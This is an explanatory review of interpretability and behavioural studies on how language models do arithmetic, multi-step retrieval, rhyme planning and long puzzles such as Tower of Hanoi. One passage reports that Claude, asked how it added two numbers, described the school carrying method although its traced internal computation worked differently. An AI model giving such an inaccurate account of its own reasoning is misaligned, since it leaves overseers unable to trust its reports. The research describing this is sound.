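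In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, so their title's claim that the model uses trigonometry is an inference. Researchers also dispute how the small modular addition networks do this step.

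### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model with 30 million artificial units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. Using a method called circuit tracing, the researchers can graph which features influence which others for a given prompt.

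For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths:

1. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to one for "about 36 plus about 60", and then to one for a sum near 92.
2. Features for the last digits lead to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

The paths meet at the answer. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, and the next closest is 85.

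This method does use a lookup table, but for pairs of digits, which needs 100 entries instead of 10,000. It also has no separate step for carrying, because the rough estimate already supplies the tens. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, however, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as before. (Written explanations can be unfaithful in this way on other tasks too.)

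The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't mention addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which Claude predicts correctly. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored list of sums would not explain this, because the model has to find the numbers to add before it can use the digit table. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama similarly reuses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

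### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A unit that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 could be responding to a position on the ten-step circle, and one that is active for answers from 150 to 180 could be responding to a position on the line. The model would then represent numbers as a helix, and the heuristics would be the units that respond to positions on it. Claude's path for the last digit resembles the ten-step circle, and its path for rough size resembles the line. This reconciliation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it.

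The two papers disagree more about how a model gets from the numbers to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules that each add some support for an answer, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a representation of the sum that the model builds and then reads. The second description has some causal support, since inserting the helix for the correct sum at the last position restored much of the correct answer's score. But this worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

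Models may also differ in how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in models trained from scratch on addition, how the text is split into tokens determines whether circles emerge. If the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and which representation develops depends randomly on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights.

None of the accounts needs a separate carry variable. This agrees with the test on Llama 3.1 8B, in which an apparent carry variable turned out to be a parasite feature.

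Claude's method reaches its answer through intermediate values and works for sums that nobody listed in advance, so it counts as an algorithm for two-digit numbers. But numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the rough estimate must be within 5 of the true sum. For longer numbers, the estimate would have to be more precise relative to the sum. The school method doesn't have this limit, because it handles one column at a time.

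### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could use a stored direct link between the two cities, or it could first retrieve Texas and then its capital. In the graph Lindsey and colleagues drew, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

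The researchers then changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it wrote words that weren't capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original run with these, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

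The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model has a stored shortcut as well as the two-step route. The swap shows that the two-step route can override the shortcut. Each step still retrieves a stored fact, but the model can apply the second step to a US state that the prompt doesn't imply.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Claude appears to consider possible rhymes before it starts writing a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two.

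Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a line that led up to "habit" instead. Inserting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made the line end in "green". The same change at any other position had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The new endings in the published examples don't rhyme with the first line, so the experiment shows that the features control the last word but doesn't show how Claude finds a rhyme.

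The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack the relevant features.

Later studies looked for planning in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reported evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme features redirected the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But the words before the rhyme did little to prepare for it. A model steered towards the new rhyme did about equally well whether the line so far came from the original run or the steered one. These models seem to choose a rhyme early but, unlike Claude with "rabbit", they don't seem to build the line around it.

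*Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as causally active only if replacing the activations there changes the upcoming rhyme. It is not enough that a probe can decode the rhyme at that position.

### Words a model is ready to use

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a simpler method on newer Claude models. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are then

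W J h

where h is the activation vector and W is the matrix that normally turns the final layer into word scores. A word with a high score is one that the activations, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write now or later. Each word also has its own direction in the activations, so researchers can exchange two words and leave everything else unchanged.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" had a high score in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

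The direction for "spider" may already contain some of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

The same exchange can also work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

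For longer calculations, the readings can show the order of the steps. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached their highest ranks in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Separate interventions confirmed that these layers matter in that order. The model therefore carried out three dependent steps across successive layers in one forward pass.

These word directions make up only a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes to intermediate concepts such as "China", and split each probe into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the word part fixed, so most of what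 the probe picked up had little effect on the answer by itself.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. This is good evidence that the model needs these representations for reasoning it doesn't write down, at least if reasoning means combining intermediate results.

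The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, in which many brain processes share a small store of information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their results on reasoning don't depend on the comparison with the brain.

### Keeping count without naming the number

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a simple kind of state tracking. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines needs some record of how many characters fit on a line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared among the high-scoring words. When they swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line break didn't move.

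When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages. The model must therefore store the length in a form that this method doesn't detect, and turn it into a number word when a question requires one.

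The same division appeared when the model continued a Spanish passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it kept writing in Spanish. So when an intervention doesn't affect a task, the model may still be tracking the state in some other form. And a state that a model can report isn't necessarily the one that guides its routine behaviour.

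Neither experiment tests a long chain of changes. The length of a line is a sum, which a transformer can compute in parallel, unlike the order of five cups after many rearrangements.

### Selected cases and replacement models

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published cases from these successes and call them existence proofs. Such cases don't show how much of a model's behaviour works in the same way, but they do count against the claim that language models never compute intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues report rates for sets of two-step prompts, but only for questions whose intermediate step is known and usually has a one-token name.

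The addition studies are selective too. Both ran their interventions only on problems the models had answered correctly, and GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. When Nikankin and colleagues examined failures in Llama3-8B, they found that enough rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, but those rules supported the correct answer slightly less than they did on problems it got right.

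The graphs are also incomplete. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs can show what information moves between positions but not why (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). In one example, where Claude gives the opposite of "small" in French, the graph omits a crucial link that runs through attention. To make the graphs readable, the researchers also remove about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

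More fundamentally, the replacement model may work differently from the original. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model agreed with it on the most likely next token in only half of cases, although the test left out easy predictions. Added corrections make the outputs match exactly on each prompt studied, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

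Lindsey and colleagues reply mainly that they test the graphs by intervening on the original model. This answers much of the objection, since a feature that existed only in the replacement could hardly change the original model's output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But the procedure fixes the activations of the earlier layers, so some effects inside the network necessarily match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final output.

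Some interventions also push the activations far beyond their normal range. The researchers had to insert the synonym features at six times their usual strength to make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite. Swaps can produce parasite features. The word directions of Gurnee and colleagues are less open to this objection because they come from general text rather than from a search for swaps that work on a particular task.

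All the experiments on Claude come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat them because the company doesn't release the weights. Anthropic did invite outside comments on the 2026 work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Researchers can apply the method to open models, as the explainer *J-Space* does with a small example. The two main addition studies and the later work on rhyme use open models, so other groups can check those results directly.

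## Tests that change the problem or trace the training data

Researchers can learn about a model's methods without examining its activations. They can change a problem and compare the answers, or estimate which training documents made an answer more likely. Changing the problem needs no access to the weights, so outsiders can test commercial models this way.

A lookup table, a set of heuristics and a general algorithm should respond differently:

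| Test | Lookup table | Heuristics | General algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change names or numbers that shouldn't affect the method | Fails unless it also contains the new version | Succeeds where its rules still apply | Succeeds as before |
| Change the rules | Gives the old answer or none | Often gives the old answer | Succeeds if it can take the new rule as input |
| Add more steps | Fails where the entries run out | Fails on unfamiliar combinations | Succeeds, apart from slips |
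| Remove information that the task requires | May still find a matching entry | May still answer from other clues | Can only guess |
| Trace the training documents | Finds documents that state the answer | Finds documents with similar cases | Finds documents that show the procedure |

Real results rarely match one column exactly. A large lookup table may contain the altered problem, and a system that carries out an algorithm unreliably will make mistakes on long problems.

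### New rules, names and numbers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. With the carried 1, the next column also adds up to nine. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was almost perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9. Across 11 kinds of task, models usually did worse under the new rules but still better than chance.

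These results are evidence against the models using only a table of base-10 sums, since such a table would give correct base-9 answers only where the two bases agree. They also show that much of the models' skill depended on the usual rules. But a model can fail in base 9 and still have an algorithm for base 10. For example, the method that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on a learned table of last digits. In that table, 7 + 2 ends in 9, a digit that base 9 doesn't have.

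People might also do worse in base 9, especially if they had little time. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and GPT models on a different task, letter puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a new order. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Other researchers replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when allowed to write and run code, which suggests that it had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet rather than finding the analogy.

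*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers, without changing the rules. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem, and it fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. The paper also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

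A model that only looked up stored problems would have failed on almost every new version, and these models didn't. The kiwi error looks more like the result of a heuristic, since numbers in school problems nearly always matter and "but" often introduces something to subtract. Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

New exams provide a natural version of the same test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower. The researchers suspect that the older problems were in the training data.

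### More steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can combine many simple steps, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. From 3, 5, 4, 1, for example, the best choice is 3 and 4. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right. Further training on multiplication made GPT-3, an earlier model, almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised, but not on larger ones. Correct answers also tended to occur where the training data contained the same partial calculations. The paper concludes that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have stored, without a general method for combining them.

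The match with stored pieces is direct evidence for this view. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because errors accumulate in any long calculation. The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* centres on this ambiguity.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, published their paper in June 2025 and revised it in November. They wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

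- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. They can only move forward, by sliding or by jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
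- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that answer more directly. The pairs included DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move.

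On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

The amount of text that reasoning models wrote before answering first grew with the size of the puzzle. Near the point of collapse it shrank, although they were mostly far below the token limit. OpenAI's o3-mini showed this most clearly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less so. The researchers also checked the partial solutions in Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles it often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, while on the hardest it never found one. (Whether such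 text produces the final answer is a separate question.)

When the researchers put a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models only had to carry out its steps, but their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. They argue that finding a solution should take much more work than following instructions, so the models must have trouble following logical steps.

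Performance also varied between puzzles in ways the number of moves can't explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. This pattern fits models that use heuristics learned from examples better than models that use a general search method.

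### Output limits and impossible puzzles

A quick reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. Lawsen argues that the experiments confuse reasoning with typing. A model needs about ten tokens to write each move in Tower of Hanoi, so the length of the answer soon becomes a problem:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no mistake at 99.9 per cent per move |
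|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97 per cent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77 per cent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36 per cent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2 per cent |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the solution for 15 discs. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints that solution. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials.

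Lawsen also pointed out a mistake in the River Crossing tests. The puzzles with six or more pairs used a boat for three people, which makes them impossible to solve, and the models got zero for not solving them.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and dropped Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs and River Crossing with six or more pairs from the revised paper. But the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, as Lawsen concedes. The models also make their first wrong moves early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that stopped only to save space would have produced a correct but incomplete list of moves.

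The programs are also weak evidence, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could reproduce a solution from memory. As with parity, a model that writes a correct program may still be unable to carry out the steps itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about length in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by rerunning the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. It also wrote less per request when the puzzle was too hard, although no single answer was long. The length of the answer therefore can't fully explain either the collapse or the falling effort. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth without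 breaking a rule or making progress.

River Crossing gave very different results. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large puzzle is easier because its solution repeats the same steps: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With a boat for three, few sequences of moves work and the model has to search for one, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

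### Small errors in long answers

The last column of the table above is calculated for a model that follows the right algorithm but makes an independent mistake once in a thousand moves. Its success rate would fall from 77 per cent with 8 discs to 2 per cent with 12, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A sudden collapse can therefore occur without any change in the model's method.

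Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop this idea. They found that independent mistakes didn't fit their data well, and propose instead that small errors in attention build up over a long text until they push the model towards a wrong token. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r reflects the amount of noise per token and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

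a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 steps, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400.

They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included multiplication and the list task from *Faith and Fate*. For Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the discs at random so that a memorized solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a simple algorithm for choosing which disc to move. At step n, the model writes n in binary and finds the last 1. Step 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. As in Apple's experiments, accuracy fell for long sequences, and it followed the formula.

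Both teams found that supplying an algorithm doesn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues think this shows that models fail to follow logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli think reasoning isn't the problem, since the model no longer has to work anything out. The result fits Raju and Netrapalli's view well, because supplying the algorithm should make little difference if models mainly have trouble carrying out steps. Whether carrying out steps reliably is part of reasoning depends on the definition.

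The researchers adjust two numbers in the formula for each model and task, so a good fit is only modest evidence about what happens in the attention layers. Changing the prompt gave them some support. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash multiplied more accurately this way than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, which suggests that Flash had been losing track of the digits.

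The formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition, but it worked again when the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model chooses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it uses something closer to a collection of procedures than a single algorithm.

One of Apple's observations is also hard to explain by slips alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but made an error before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs starts by moving the top 10, using exactly the same 1,023 moves as the solution for 10. A system that carried out the algorithm with a constant error rate should do equally well on the early moves of both puzzles. Claude may have approached the larger puzzle differently, perhaps by working out less before it answered.

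*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that corrects slips by treating every move as a separate small task and taking repeated answers until one leads by a set number of votes. It solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Without correction, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this. The language model carries out the individual steps, while the surrounding program coordinates the whole procedure. The result therefore shows that the model can carry out the steps, but not that it could manage the whole sequence alone.

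*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that sides with Apple, concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, though it gives no measurements. Nobody would infer from those mistakes that these people were using a lookup table.

### Later models

Newer models can carry out longer sequences of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a simple task in which each step is to look up a value and combine it with a running result. In a single response, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large gap between models from the same year suggests that the number of steps a model can complete depends on its training and design as well as on the task.

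The pattern of collapse remained in *BeyondBench* (2025), where most open models could solve Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more. But accuracy on arithmetic and sorting declined gradually. GPT-5 scored about 72 per cent on the benchmark's hard problems.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of six models on nine puzzles. All six solved the two easiest levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed there but did far better than the others at finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, passing every level up to the sixth. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and no model solved the fifth.

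This unevenness suggests the models have learned methods that work for particular kinds of problem and don't transfer well. Utsho and colleagues also take the sudden collapses as a sign of heuristics, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. But their own paper gives the chance of success as roughly pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting one step right and L is the number of steps. In Tower of Hanoi, this formula produces a sudden drop even if the model uses the right algorithm.

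All these models date from 2025, so later models may not fail at the same points. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses Apple's critique alongside later successes in research mathematics, including a well-known open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. A model can do such work and still make mistakes in a long list of simple moves, because the two tasks require different abilities.

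### Taking away the instructions

A high score can be misleading if a model could have achieved it without doing the task. To check this, researchers remove information that the task requires. If the model still scores well, it must have used something else.

One example is the dispute over Centaur, a version of the language model Llama that Binz and colleagues trained further on records of people taking part in 160 psychology experiments. Given the instructions for an experiment and a person's earlier choices, Centaur predicts the next choice. It did so better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and Binz and colleagues suggested that a single model might capture many aspects of human thought.

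Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. The researchers altered the input in three ways:

- **No instructions.** They kept only the description of each tree, choice and reward.
- **Choices only.** They removed everything except the keys the person had pressed.
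- **Misleading instructions.** They told the model always to answer J, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's behavior better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when its instructions were removed or replaced with misleading ones. With only the list of key presses, it did so on two of the four. It did worse in every case than with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

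The condition with only key presses supports this best, because it leaves no information about the task. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit such habits without representing gardens or rewards. The other two conditions give weaker support. Without instructions, a model could often work out the task from the choices and rewards. When the instructions are to answer J but the record shows someone pressing different keys, ignoring the instructions gives better predictions, and Centaur was trained to predict what people do. Still, the control shows that a good fit to human choices is weak evidence that a model makes those choices as people do. Critics quoted by Science (2025) had other reasons for doubt, including Centaur's ability to recall far more digits than people can.

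### Which documents influenced an answer

Instead of changing the problem, researchers can ask where the ability to solve it came from. Retraining a language model without each of its documents would be far too expensive, so they estimate the effect with an influence function. In simplified form, the influence of a document d on an answer is

I(d) = ∇log p(answer) · H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

Each ∇ term is a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer or the document more probable. The matrix H describes how the training error curves around the final weights, and researchers approximate it because it is enormous. Without H, the formula compares the two gradients. A document has a positive influence if learning to predict it also makes the answer more likely.

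In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training text. Some of the questions were factual, while others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and the set of documents was largely different for each question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer or the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed. These documents often showed how to solve such problems, with a formula or code.

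We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from demonstrations, and it is hard to explain with a table of stored answers. A document about slopes that helps with many different pairs of points is unlikely to contain the answer for each pair. The evidence is indirect, because influence functions are approximations and the sample was a small part of the training data, so the researchers could have missed documents that stated an answer. Tracing also identifies what a model learned from but doesn't show how the model stored what it learned. A model could learn a set of narrow rules from documents that demonstrate a general method. For example, the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied add with many small rules, although textbooks teach carrying.

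## Whether written and hidden reasoning steps do the work

Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they write a chain of thought first. Suppose a model is asked to work out 3 × 14 + 8, writes "14 + 14 = 28, 28 + 14 = 42, 42 + 8 = 50" and answers 50. We can ask separately whether writing the text helped by giving the model more computation, whether the content of the text caused the answer, and whether the text describes the process that produced the answer.

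- If the model fails when it has to answer at once, but succeeds after a row of dots, the extra computation helps even without the words.
- If we change the written 42 to 52 and the model answers 60, it is using the number in the text.
- The model may still have recalled 3 × 14 = 42 from memory without adding any 14s. The written 42 then leads to the answer, but the text gives a false account of where the 42 came from.

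The model may also have settled on 50 before it wrote anything, in which case the text did none of the work.

### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers with four layers to answer after a row of meaningless filler tokens. They used two tasks:

- **3SUM.** The input is a list of short digit strings, and the network has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.
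- **2SUM-Transform.** The network counts the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits are in disguise. Each has moved up by some amount, and only the last symbol of the input shows which set of shifts applies.

On 3SUM with 12 strings, the network was right every time with dots and 66 per cent of the time without them, which is close to the score from guessing. On 2SUM-Transform, where the filler repeated the input between the dots, it scored 93.6 per cent with filler, 78.7 per cent without, and 95.1 per cent with written steps.

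A dot adds no information, but the network computes a separate set of activations at each one. One layer can add a different pair of strings at each position, and the next can check for a third string that completes a pair. The network processes all the pairs in parallel, so dots make the computation wider but not deeper. Enough written steps can apparently take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but dots can't.

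The networks also needed special training to use the dots. Half of their training sequences contained dots, and the other half contained chains of thought that split the problem into independent sums. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks without dots. Networks also didn't learn to use dots from chains of thought in which later steps depended on earlier results.

Commercial models of that period, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler. Some larger models now benefit from it without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", accuracy rose from 54 to 72 per cent. The filler helped only when it came after the question, as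 we would expect, since the model's computation at earlier tokens can't use later ones.

Brauer and colleagues also traced the hidden calculation. When the model added two atomic numbers, the first was readable at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the total was not. To test whether the model used these activations, the researchers copied the cached values at 100 dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. So the dots carry part of the calculation, though copying their values rarely transfers the whole answer.

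### Changing what the text says

Experiments with filler tokens show that a model can benefit from extra tokens regardless of their content. To test whether the content of an ordinary chain of thought matters, researchers have to change it.

The clearest evidence comes from calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) studied long multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from stored solutions to smaller problems. Models did just as well when the chain contained only the intermediate results, so the surrounding words contributed little. When the researchers replaced some of the intermediate results with random values, the later steps and the answer changed too, so the written numbers served as memory, much like variables in a program.

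The effect extends beyond numbers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used requests for which three models named a particular item more than 99 per cent of the time, and inserted text into the chain of thought to steer them away from it. DeepSeek-R1 still named the item in 26 or 44 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of text, and the two Qwen models did so in fewer than 15 per cent. This shows that models act on what the chain contains. But the inserted text may have worked as an instruction, so the result is weaker evidence about the steps a model writes itself.

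Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested a model's own sentences by letting it continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it. They kept only those continuations of the second kind that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They then compared the two sets of answers:

importance = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a))

where P(a) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with it. If 30 per cent of continuations are right without the sentence and 80 per cent are right with it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.58. If the sentence makes no difference, it is 0.

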